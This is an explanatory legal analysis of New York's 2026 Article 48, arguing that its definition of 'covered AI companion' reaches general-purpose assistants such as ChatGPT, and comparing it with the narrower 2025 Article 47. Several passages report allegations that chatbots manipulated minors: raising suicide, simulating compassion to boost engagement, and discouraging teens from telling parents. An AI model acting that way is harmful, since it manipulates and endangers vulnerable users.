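# Why New York's 2026 definition of "covered AI companion" reaches ChatGPT-style assistants

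## The law New York signed and the chatbots it concerns

Article 48 of New York's General Business Law restricts how AI chatbots may behave toward people under eighteen. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a business that provides a "covered AI companion", the statute's term for the chatbots it regulates, may not offer minors any of twelve kinds of feature, which range from flattery and simulated friendship to the encouragement of suicide. On its plain wording, the definition covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants that people use to draft letters or do homework, as well as the virtual-girlfriend apps that the term suggests.

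### The signing and the attorney general's powers

The bill, numbered S9051B in the Senate and A10379C in the Assembly, is now Chapter 368 of the laws of 2026. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, introduced it on 27 January 2026, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, Gonzalez developed it with the office of Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's safety online. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in June and the Assembly passed it the next day.

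LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, at the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose sixteen-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. LaCasse also noted that companies have only about nine weeks to prepare between the signature and the first day of enforcement.

Chapter 368 has the wording of the bill's third version, print B, because a New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. Print B sets the January start date, which Levy (2026) also gives in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that works through the bill text, mentions a news report with a start date of 1 June 2027, which Bot Mutiny could not reconcile with the text. The post also points to an approval memo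 on the Senate's page for the bill. Governors sometimes use such memos to record changes that legislators have agreed to pass later. A memo cannot amend a statute by itself, so the start date remains 1 January unless the Legislature changes it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the article. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lets that office sue for an order stopping a violation, for damages and restitution, and for civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also make a company surrender its profits from the violation and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Companies whose main asset is a trained model may well fear losing it more than they fear the civil penalties.

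The act does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum total fine is hard to determine. If an operator (the person or business that provides the chatbot to a user) offers one restricted feature to a thousand minors, the maximum is $25,000 if that counts as one violation and $25 million if each minor counts separately.

Families cannot bring their own suits under Article 48. The January version of the bill would have let injured people sue for damages, including punitive damages, but the signed version has no such provision. Members of the public can complain through a website that the attorney general must maintain. The act voids any contract term that waives or burdens enforcement, so operators cannot use their terms of service to escape liability. A court must also hold affiliated companies liable together if they deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid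 liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery.

The article applies to conduct at least partly in New York, and coverage depends on where the user is physically located. A teenager from Queens is outside the law while she uses a chatbot on holiday in Florida. Who made the underlying model matters less than who provides the chatbot to the user. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, warns that a brand that runs a licensed model in its own chat window should not assume that compliance is only its vendor's problem.

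### How a chatbot carries a conversation

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video by imitating patterns in its training material. A spam filter also learns from examples, but it isn't generative because it only classifies existing messages.

Most of the systems at issue run on language models. Given some text, a language model calculates which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of writing, then on examples and ratings of good replies, so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. A chatbot is such a model with an interface for typing or speaking to it.

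In most chatbots, the model retains nothing between replies. The surrounding application keeps the transcript, called the conversation's context, and sends all of it to the model with every new message. If a girl types that her dog died this morning and three messages later asks for help with an essay on loyalty, the model receives both messages together, and its essay advice may well open with a kind word about the dog. Each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long conversation the application drops or condenses the oldest parts.

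When the girl closes the window and starts a new conversation, the context is empty again, unless the product has a memory feature. This feature is added to the application and usually leaves the model itself unchanged. The software saves past transcripts, or short notes drawn from them, and adds the relevant ones to the context of later conversations. The term for this in a California State Assembly document is "persistent conversational memory", meaning the use of information from earlier conversations in later ones.

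When the girl asks about a chemistry problem on Thursday, the application supplies a saved note about the dog, and the assistant asks how she is coping. The technique isn't very sophisticated, but she may feel that the assistant knows her. Brinsa sees a hard tradeoff for designers, since recalling a personal disclosure can make an assistant more useful and also make the exchange feel like a continuing relationship. New York's list of restricted features includes some uses of this kind of memory, regardless of why the designer built it.

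### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Companies build and market companion apps to act as a friend, a partner or a character. On Character.AI, one of the best known, users can create a character and talk with it. *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*, a briefing by the law firm Carpenter Wellington, lists friendship, therapeutic support and romance among the relationships these products can simulate, and distinguishes them from chatbots that merely carry out tasks. When New York's first law on AI companions, Article 47, took effect in 2025, state officials similarly described systems that may recall personal details and adapt their personality to the user, and that are designed to keep the user engaged. Their announcement appears in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

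General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no fixed role of this sort. They open with an empty text box and take questions on almost anything, from tax forms to Python errors.

Companion apps and general-purpose assistants differ mainly in design and marketing, and only slightly in technology. Both can run on the same language model. Much of the difference comes from instructions that the operator places before the conversation, where the user can't see them. These might describe a devoted boyfriend called Leo who hates goodbyes, or a brisk, neutral helper. A user can get part of the way to the same result by asking an ordinary assistant to play Leo. Operators train their models to refuse certain requests, but the underlying technology doesn't prevent an assistant from serving as a companion. Often the user doesn't need to ask for one, because someone who starts working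 on an essay may be writing about loneliness two hours later in the same chat.

*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used AI chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The study gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI as examples and did not separate assistants from companion apps, so the figure does not show how many young people had turned to each for emotional support.

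In support of the law, the governor's office cited a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media about what it called AI companions. Of the 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 surveyed, 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). As Popular AI notes, the survey measured use and cannot establish that the products caused anything.

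Some of the gravest allegations in the debate concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide at sixteen, were among the families who pushed for the law, and they have sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*, reports their claim that ChatGPT brought up suicide at twelve times the rate Adam did. At least eight states sued OpenAI in the same month that Hochul signed the bill. Arizona's complaint alleges that the chatbot pushes teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replies that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. A court may reject the allegations, but a legislature that took them seriously would have had an obvious reason to cover general-purpose assistants as well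 as companion apps.

### How the statute fits together

Article 48 works in four steps. It first defines the systems it covers, roughly any generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It then exempts some of them. *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026), a staff report from the Finger Lakes region, summarises the exemptions as covering narrowly limited customer-service systems, research or technical-assistance tools, and internal business systems. For the remaining systems, the article lists twelve restricted features and uses an age check to determine who may receive them.

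A fifteen-year-old in Buffalo might ask a general-purpose assistant to explain photosynthesis. If the plain reading of the definition is right, the assistant is a covered AI companion, and no exemption fits a consumer product that responds on any topic. The operator may still give her the explanation, because it involves none of the twelve features. But if the reply ended by saying how much the assistant missed her yesterday, it would suggest a human emotion, which is one of the twelve. The operator may offer such a feature only to users whom a permitted age check has shown to be adults.

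A covered chatbot can still operate in New York. Popular AI says the operator must either remove the restricted features for New York users or establish that the person who wants them is an adult. An assistant without those features can stay open to children.

While the bill was pending, the Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, warned in a memo of 9 May that the bill would "effectively ban minors from accessing increasingly essential online and technological tools", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The signed text does not directly impose such a ban. The council's warning makes most sense as a prediction about how companies will respond. Because a language model's output varies between conversations, an operator cannot always guarantee that its assistant will never flatter a child, and it might decide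 that turning children away is safer than risking a violation. Some operators may well do so, but the law leaves that decision to them.

### A companion law for chatbots that few people call companions

Article 48 is titled "Prohibition on unsafe AI companion features for minors". At the signing, Hochul promised an end to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". Levy, reporting for the Associated Press, and LaCasse both called the regulated products companion chatbots. A parent who followed the news could reasonably have concluded that the law covered Character.AI and its competitors but not the assistants children use for homework.

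The general definition depends on the interface and the manner of the responses, and any chatbot that carries context through a conversation seems to qualify. It does not require friendship or romance, and it sets no condition on how a company markets its product. The wording looked less odd under the bill's first title. In January, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) used the same defining words for an "advanced chatbot" rather than a companion. In May, supporters were still handing out a fact sheet, Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), under the heading "Advanced AI Chatbots". The label changed before the bill reached Hochul's desk, but the defining words stayed the same.

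The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, listed tutoring tools, coding assistants, shopping assistants and voice assistants among the products the definition would cover. Opponents have a motive to read a bill broadly, so the memo alone is weak evidence. But Brinsa, who is sympathetic to much of the law, also concludes that a general-purpose assistant can fall within it, and Popular AI warns that companies cannot assume their assistants are exempt just because they sell productivity instead of friendship.

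Bot Mutiny is more guarded. The blog presents the broad reading only as an interpretation of the act, which names no products. This caution is fair, since no court decision or regulation has yet applied the definition to ChatGPT or any other named product. Still, it is hard to find wording in the definition that would exclude ChatGPT.

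## What the words "covered AI companion" take in

Section 1800(5) of the General Business Law defines "covered AI companion" in two sentences. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the version Hochul signed, the first sentence describes a "generative artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface". The interface may work "via writing or sound", and the system must provide "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The second sentence adds that the term "includes but is not limited to an AI companion", a narrower category from the state's 2025 law that centers on a simulated human-like relationship.

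A product that is not an AI companion is covered only if it meets every element of the first sentence. Anyone arguing that ChatGPT falls outside the definition therefore has to find an element it lacks.

### Generative system, language interface, user inputs

The Legislature defined generative artificial intelligence as AI models that produce "derived synthetic content" by imitating how their "input data" is built and what it is like, and gave images, video, audio and text as examples. An AI model, under a further definition, is the component of an information system that produces outputs from inputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. ChatGPT's language model fits easily. (The "input data" here is presumably the training material. If the phrase meant the user's message, a model that answers a question instead of imitating it would hardly qualify.)

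The definition applies to a "system", however, and the Legislature left that word undefined. It most naturally means the working product, which includes the model and the application and interface around it. A file of model weights, the numbers that training produces, has no interface and can't respond to users by itself, so it is probably not a covered AI companion. Popular AI says the law does not expressly ban owning weights or using them privately on one's own computer, but someone who offers a self-hosted companion service to the public may become an operator.

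A natural language is one that people use with each other, such as English or Spanish, as opposed to programming code or a row of buttons. Typing or talking to ChatGPT meets this element. Because "including" comes before "via writing or sound", writing and sound are probably only examples, and a system that read sign language through a camera might also qualify.

Developer APIs, which let one company's software send requests to another company's model, are a harder case. The Business Council of New York State listed them among the tools the definition would cover but did not explain why. The messages sent through an API may be in plain English, but the developer reaches it by writing code, and the person who eventually chats does so in the developer's product. That product could easily be covered, but it is less clear that the API itself is.

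The last element, "responses to user inputs", requires the system to react to something the user supplies, such as a question, a spoken request or a photograph of a maths problem. An assistant that replies to prompts clearly does this. A weekly newsletter that an AI writes and sends to every subscriber would not meet the element.

### "Ongoing" and "adaptive"

The Legislature defined neither of these adjectives, so they leave the most room for argument.

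"Ongoing" could describe a single conversation, which would require the system to keep replying as the user asks more questions. It could also describe an exchange that continues across sessions, so that a user can leave and resume it days later.

"Adaptive" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that each reply takes account of what the user said earlier in the chat, or that the product adjusts to a particular person over weeks of use.

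Two other readings of "adaptive" seem less likely. The first would count any answer that depends on the question. Under that reading, a pocket calculator gives adaptive responses, and the word adds almost nothing to "responses to user inputs". Courts try to avoid interpretations that make a word redundant. The second would require the model itself to change as it talks to people. Most commercial chatbots, including companion apps, don't do this, so the first sentence of the definition would cover very little.

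A general-purpose assistant fits both adjectives on either plausible reading. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT what caused the First World War and complains that the answer is too hard. ChatGPT then gives a simpler answer, which continues the exchange and adapts to her complaint. A week later, the saved transcript or the memory feature lets her continue from where she stopped.

The choice of reading would matter more for an assistant that saved no chats and remembered nothing between sessions. If "ongoing" requires continuity across sessions, the definition might not cover it. The list of twelve restricted features gives a good reason to doubt this reading. One of them is the use of a user's health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. An operator might well remove memory altogether to comply. On the cross-session reading, that could take the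 product outside Article 48 entirely, and the operator would then be free under that article to offer children the other eleven features, including encouragement of self-harm. It's hard to believe that legislators intended this. On the single-conversation reading, the assistant stays covered even without memory.

### What the definition does not require

The definition in section 1800(5) does not depend on a product's purpose or marketing, so a company could not exempt its chatbot by printing "this is a productivity tool" on every screen.

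New York's definition also doesn't require a system to seem human. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026). New York's definition has nearly the same phrase about adaptive responses but omits "human-like" and has no relationship test, so an assistant that answers in flat, mechanical prose can still qualify. The Business Council found a similar contrast with another New York bill, S.7263, which defines chatbots as systems that "simulate human-like conversation" to provide information and services.

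A system also does not need to remember its users. Memory was part of the state's 2025 definition. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* summarises that definition as covering systems that simulate a sustained relationship by recalling past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up conversations about personal matters. The 2026 definition includes those systems, but its first sentence does not repeat their traits.

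An operator can be "any person" or business that provides a covered AI companion to a user, with no minimum for users, revenue or computing power. A student in Albany who puts a free, open-ended homework bot online for her classmates may be an operator, just as OpenAI is. The definition of "covered AI companion" also does not depend on whether children are likely to use the product. A chatbot for people planning their retirement can meet it, although an exemption might apply if the chatbot could discuss nothing else.

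### Applying the definition to six products

The results below concern the definition alone, since a product that meets it may still be exempt.

| Product | What decides the case | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant | Ongoing, adaptive responses | Covered |
| Companion app | Ongoing, adaptive responses, or status as an AI companion | Covered |
| Scripted telephone menu | Generative AI | Not covered |
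| One-shot image generator | Ongoing responses | Probably not covered |
| AI search summary | Ongoing responses | Probably not covered without follow-up questions |
| Voice assistant | Generative AI | Depends on the software behind the voice |

A companion app usually qualifies in two ways, because it holds a conversation and simulates the relationship that makes it an AI companion. The second way could matter for an older app that picks from prewritten replies. It generates nothing new, but the sentence about AI companions would still cover it if it met the 2025 definition.

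A telephone menu does not meet the definition, even if callers can speak to it, because software that recognises the word "billing" and plays a recording is sorting speech into categories and giving an answer that a person wrote in advance. If the company replaces the menu with a language model that composes its own answers, the phone line probably becomes a covered AI companion, and the company has to rely on the customer-service exemption.

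An image generator is generative, since the statute lists images as an example of synthetic content, and a user who types "a lighthouse in a storm" is using natural language. But if the program returns one picture and treats the next request as entirely new, its responses are hard to call ongoing. Being able to type another prompt isn't enough, because that would make nearly all working software "ongoing" and leave the word with no purpose. It is easier to call the responses ongoing when the user can write "make the sky darker" and get a revised version of the same picture. Many image tools are now part of general-purpose assistants, where people use them this way.

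Search summaries raise the same issue. The search engine answers a query with a paragraph, and the exchange ends there. If it takes a follow-up question and interprets it in light of the first, it counts as a chatbot under the definition, whatever the page looks like. Personalisation complicates this a bit, because a summary shaped by last month's searches adapts to the user, and someone who favoured the cross-session reading might also call it ongoing. But that reading seems the narrower of the two, so it would be odd for it to cover a product that the single-conversation reading leaves out.

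The reference to "sound" includes speech, so whether a voice assistant is covered depends on the technology behind the voice. A kitchen speaker that runs on a language model and can discuss a recipe generates content in the statutory sense, while one that only matches commands to fixed routines, such as setting a timer, does not. A manufacturer may sell both kinds under the same name, and a software update can add a language model to a speaker someone already owns.

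These cases also show that the Business Council went too far when it claimed in its memo that the definition "sweeps in every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface". The words "ongoing" and "adaptive" probably exclude at least some one-shot tools. The claim is much closer to the truth for tools that hold a conversation.

### Why the label "companion" does not narrow the definition

The natural objection to all this is that the law is about companions, and a homework assistant isn't one. The reply depends on how the article is put together:

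1. When a statute defines a term, the definition governs, even where the term suggests something else in everyday speech.
2. The first sentence of section 1800(5) defines a covered AI companion by its technology and its manner of responding, with no mention of companionship.
3. The second sentence includes AI companions without limiting the term to them, so some covered AI companions are not AI companions.
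4. The article exempts customer-service bots, which would be pointless if it covered only companions.
5. A product can therefore be covered without being a companion in the ordinary sense.

Section 1800 opens by providing that its terms "shall have the following meanings", and courts normally hold a legislature to such a clause. Under such a clause, "covered AI companion" is shorthand for its definition. The New York State Senate's January print used the term "advanced chatbot", but the change of name does not by itself alter which products the definition describes.

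I think the sentence about AI companions is the strongest textual evidence. Legislators defined both "AI companion", in subdivision 4, and "covered AI companion", in subdivision 5. If they had wanted to regulate only the first group, they could have used the first term throughout. Instead, they wrote a broader definition and stated that it was not limited to AI companions. Confining the law to AI companions would leave that statement without effect.

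An exemption is weak evidence that a law would otherwise cover the exempted product. Legislatures often exempt things that a law probably wouldn't reach anyway, to reassure the people who sell them. California's definition requires a relationship, yet it also excludes customer-service chatbots, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny*. Few of those chatbots, such as ones that track parcels, were likely to sustain a relationship with anyone.

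New York's wording is better evidence. The exemption applies where "the covered AI companion is made available to covered users solely" for customer service or one of the other listed purposes, so the drafters applied the term "covered AI companion" to customer-service bots. To qualify, such a bot must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A shoe shop's chatbot that could also answer history questions would lose the exemption, even though hardly anyone would describe it as a friend or a partner.

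The list of restricted features supports the same conclusion. Brinsa relays an observation by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, that the 2025 law used unsolicited emotional questions as one of the defining traits of an AI companion, while the new law lists them among the unsafe features. If Article 48 covered only AI companions, every covered product would have a restricted feature by definition, and the article would come close to banning them all for minors. Legislators could have written such a ban in far fewer words, so a list of removable features makes more sense if many covered products can work without them, as a general-purpose assistant can.

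### The best case for a narrower reading

There is real evidence for the narrower reading. The article's title refers to "unsafe AI companion features", and the bill's full title describes a prohibition on "artificial intelligence companions". Hochul spoke at the signing about chatbots that pose as friends and boyfriends. Gonzalez's announcement of the bill, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026), gave its aim as protecting children from the risks of AI companion chatbots. The sponsor's memo, as Brinsa describes it, discusses chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. Legislators also replaced a neutral term, "advanced chatbot", with one that contains the word "companion".

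In the careful version of this argument, the label helps interpret the two undefined adjectives but does not override the definition. "Ongoing" would mean something like having a continuing relationship, and "adaptive" would mean adjusting to the user as a person, the way a companion does, so a chatbot that explains photosynthesis would have neither quality.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) offers some precedent for reading a definition in light of the term it defines. The case involved a federal ban on chemical weapons and a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The statute's definition of a chemical weapon covered this on its face, but the US Supreme Court held that the ban did not apply, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she had done chemical warfare. But the Court was also reluctant to let a federal statute reach a local crime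 that states usually prosecute. That concern does not arise when New York interprets its own consumer law, and New York's courts need not follow the decision. The chemical weapons statute also has no sentence like the one in section 1800(5) that expressly extends the term beyond companions.

The evidence about the bill's aims is also more mixed than the titles suggest. In a fact sheet circulated on 19 May for a bill it had helped to develop, Common Sense Media argued that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than AI companions, and that the general-purpose ones "can produce the same types of harm". It described how a child who starts with schoolwork and moves on to personal matters may come to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. Bores, the Assembly sponsor, told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers had to regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like that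 of Adam Raine, whose family blames ChatGPT. The fact sheet is not a statement by the Legislature, and it predates the new label. Still, it would be strange to cite ChatGPT as a reason for the bill and then pass one that didn't cover it.

Even if a court accepted the narrower reading of the two adjectives, it might not help ChatGPT much, because an assistant that saves chats, recalls personal details and adjusts its tone to the user does continue over time and adapt to the person. Coding assistants and tutoring tools that keep to their subject would be most likely to benefit. To exclude ChatGPT, a court would probably have to add a requirement that the product be designed for companionship, which appears in the 2025 definition but not in the 2026 one.

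### Who reported that the law reaches general-purpose chatbots

Both sides of the debate read the bill broadly months before it was signed. The Business Council objected in a May memo that the bill would capture "general-purpose AI platforms", while Common Sense Media, in a fact sheet, presented their inclusion as a reason to vote for it. Supporters had less reason than opponents to exaggerate the bill's reach. Both documents discussed the earlier label, "advanced chatbot", but relied on the defining words that remained in the signed text.

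After the signing, this reading came mainly from commentators who had worked through the statute, first Bot Mutiny, with reservations, and then Popular AI and Brinsa. All three reasoned from section 1800(5) and the narrow exemptions. Their agreement shows that people who read the text naturally interpret it this way, but their interpretations are not three independent pieces of evidence. None of them had a statement from the attorney general to rely on.

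Most news coverage did not address which products the definition covers. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, used the general word "chatbots" in the headline, as did Yanes and Gioino. Neither that word nor "companion" in the Associated Press report is a finding about the definition. In the Associated Press report, Levy quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum on the law's vague wording, but Gluck's complaint was about which behaviour is unlawful, and she did not comment there on which products are covered.

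Two professional summaries suggest the narrower reading. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, a legislative tracker's update from June, called the bill companion chatbot regulation. The law firm Fox Rothschild wrote that it applies to "AI companions that provide ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The firm replaced the statute's "generative artificial intelligence system" with "AI companions", which makes the label a condition of coverage. Neither summary argues for this change, and it may only be a result of condensing the statute. A company that relied on Fox Rothschild's sentence alone could wrongly conclude that the law doesn't cover its homework assistant.

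In criticising the law, the technology industry has assumed that it reaches widely. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. But if the attorney general sues one of those members over a general-purpose assistant, that company may argue that the assistant is not a covered AI companion.

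## How New York's 2025 law defined an AI companion more narrowly

New York already had a law on companion chatbots when the Legislature took up Article 48. Article 47 of the General Business Law passed with the 2025 state budget and took effect on 5 November 2025. At the time, Governor Hochul's office described AI companions as systems that pose as "an AI friend or romantic partner", Flack Broadcasting reported. The law's definition is close to that description, and it gives the maker of a general-purpose assistant several ways to argue that its product isn't covered.

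### The test in section 1700(4)

Paragraph (a) of the definition, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers an AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

1. retaining information on earlier interactions or sessions, and on the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and "facilitate ongoing engagement";
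2. asking unprompted or unsolicited questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Paragraph (b) adds that human relationships include intimate, romantic and platonic ones, as well as companionship. A chatbot that plays a friend can therefore qualify, just as one that plays a romantic partner can.

A system must have all three behaviours to meet the definition. The drafters joined the second to the third with "and", whereas they used "or" in the list of exclusions, where any one item is enough. In *Chatbot Laws*, a survey of state statutes, Eichen and Leong (2026) also read the definition as requiring all three behaviours, and they put it in the narrowest of three groups. They expect the second behaviour to be the main limit, because a system that never asks about feelings unprompted may fall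 outside the law.

The three behaviours are also not enough by themselves, because the system must be "designed to simulate" a relationship through them. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, a chart of how chatbot bills define their subject, class New York's definition as based on behaviour and contrast it with definitions based on the developer's intent. Eichen and Leong put more weight on the word "designed". The text supports both descriptions, but the emphasis matters for an assistant that starts acting like a friend without anyone having planned it. That assistant may well be an AI companion if behaviour is the test, but if design is, the attorney general would need evidence of what the company set out to build, such as its instructions to the model or the qualities it rewarded in training. Behaviour would still count as evidence of design, because a company that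 sees its chatbot asking after users' feelings and doesn't change it has made a kind of design choice.

The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), a bill introduced that March to create the same Article 47, had a broader definition. It covered AI used to "simulate social human interaction" by remembering the user, asking questions, giving advice and conversing about personal well-being. The definition did not mention design or a sustained relationship, and it did not limit what the questions could be about. An assistant that remembers a user's insomnia, asks how much coffee she drinks and suggests an earlier bedtime would come close to meeting the whole definition. The March bill excluded only customer-service systems, while the enacted law has two further exclusions.

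### The exclusion for efficiency, research and technical assistance

Paragraph (c) excludes three kinds of system. Two are systems that a business uses solely for customer service, or solely for internal purposes and employee productivity. The third, which matters most for general-purpose assistants, is any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, or for research or technical assistance.

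Because of the word "primarily", a system can qualify for the 2025 exemption even if it can discuss other things, which the corresponding exemption in the 2026 law does not allow. For example, a research assistant that will also talk about a break-up can still qualify if its maker built and sold it mainly for research.

Both verbs in the exclusion refer to the company's choices. In the law firm summary *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, Mitrani restates the exclusion as covering systems "used primarily" for those purposes, which would make it depend on how people use them. If a company builds and advertises an assistant for office work but most of its customers use it for comfort, the exclusion probably still applies under the statute's wording, but probably not under Mitrani's.

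The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) points out in a review of chatbot bills that exclusions of this kind are hard to apply to products with several purposes. New York's use of "primarily" at least requires a court to look for the main purpose, but the Legislature did not say how to measure it.

### A general-purpose assistant with memory switched on

Suppose a man in Syracuse uses a general-purpose assistant at home. He asks it to help him plan a budget after his divorce, and the memory feature saves a note about the separation. Over the next few weeks, he asks for recipes and help with a spreadsheet, and on some evenings he talks about how the divorce is going.

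The assistant almost certainly meets the first element. It has retained information from earlier sessions and uses it to personalise later ones. This gives the man a reason to come back, because he doesn't have to explain his situation again, though the provider might argue that memory exists to make answers useful and has nothing to do with "ongoing engagement". Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*, another law firm's analysis, notes that "prior interactions or user sessions" is undefined and could have several meanings. If he switched memory off, a court would have to decide whether an earlier message in the same chat is a prior interaction. With memory on, the saved note seems to satisfy any of those meanings.

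The third element is also fairly easy to meet in his case, since the assistant keeps up a conversation about his divorce. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, reports that people increasingly use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots for emotional support and companionship, as he does. This is evidence of how people use the products, but it doesn't settle what the companies designed them for.

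The second element, asking unsolicited emotional questions, is much more arguable. If a user writes that he hasn't slept since his separation and the assistant asks how he is feeling, the provider can say that the question responds directly to what he wrote. If he asks for a lasagne recipe and the assistant asks whether his evenings are still lonely, the question is clearly unsolicited. The statute sets no minimum number of such questions, so it's unclear whether one would be enough. The statute's design requirement suggests that it wouldn't, at least if the provider had instructed the model to avoid such questions.

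New York's law also requires the questions to be about emotion. Gluck and Fryc found that bills in Virginia and Tennessee followed New York's model but left out this requirement, so "How many people are you cooking for?" might count under those bills, though it does not in New York.

The remaining question is design. The provider would say that it built a tool for answering questions and that a warm tone is only good manners. But the eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege that it designed ChatGPT to simulate human compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court found this to be true, it would help anyone trying to show that ChatGPT is an AI companion. It might not be enough, though, because a doctor can show compassion during a ten-minute appointment without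 starting a sustained relationship. Moreover, the states are suing under their own consumer protection laws, which don't use New York's test.

New York's attorney general, who enforces Article 47, may already be gathering relevant evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reported in June that her office had subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, among other subjects. These documents could show why the company built its memory feature. Reuters did not connect the subpoena to Article 47.

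Even if the attorney general proved all of this, the provider could still rely on the exclusion. It would point to advertisements about writing, coding and research, and argue that companionship is at most a side use. That argument is reasonable but not certain to succeed, because "efficiency improvements" is a poor description of a late-night talk about loneliness, even if it fits drafting an email, and companies promote general-purpose assistants for many things besides work. Knobbe Martens cites a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a coming version of ChatGPT would be able to "act like a friend". A court might take that as evidence that OpenAI markets ChatGPT for companionship, or it might treat friendliness as one option in a product that people mostly use for other things.

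The provider has the easier task in this dispute because the attorney general must establish the design and all three behaviours and then defeat the exclusion, while the provider needs to win on only one of these points. The 2025 law probably doesn't cover an assistant that rarely asks about feelings unprompted. An assistant that remembers a user's troubles and regularly brings them up is a much closer case.

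### Lawyers who read the 2025 law more broadly

Some law firms have described Article 47 broadly enough to cover such assistants. Manatt calls the definition broad and reads it as covering chatbots that "act as an AI companion" as well as those designed to be one. On that reading, the assistant in Syracuse could be an AI companion because of how it behaves with him, whatever its maker intended. Knobbe Martens discusses ChatGPT and Meta AI at the start of its analysis and describes the law as applying to companions "capable of" the listed behaviours. That test would be very easy to meet, since nearly any modern chatbot can ask how someone feels.

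Neither firm says that ChatGPT is an AI companion under Article 47, and both readings depend on words that the Legislature didn't use. The statute uses "designed to simulate", where Manatt uses "act as" and Knobbe Martens uses "capable of". (California's law does refer to capability, and Knobbe Martens was describing the two laws together.) Manatt also regards the excluded products as tools that would clearly fall outside the definition even without the exclusions, which offers little guidance on a product that people use both as a productivity tool and as a confidant.

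Other firms read the law more narrowly. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) says the law targets systems that simulate human-like companionship "rather than ordinary task-based chatbots". Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* stresses that the law exempts several common uses of chatbots. These descriptions fit the law's text better, although an open-ended assistant with a memory is not quite an ordinary task-based chatbot.

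### What Article 48 borrowed and what it left behind

Article 48 uses only part of the 2025 definition. In the New York State Senate's text of the signed bill, section 1800(4) gives "AI companion" the meaning in "paragraphs (a) and (b)" of section 1700(4). Those paragraphs contain the three behaviours and the list of relationships. The exclusions are in paragraph (c), so the 2026 law does not adopt them.

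The omission looks deliberate. The New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), a bill introduced in April to ban toys containing AI companions, uses the whole definition in "subdivision four", including its exclusions. Different sponsors wrote the two bills, but the toy bill shows how easily a drafter could have kept paragraph (c). Article 48 also has its own exemptions with stricter conditions, and a second, looser set would have weakened them.

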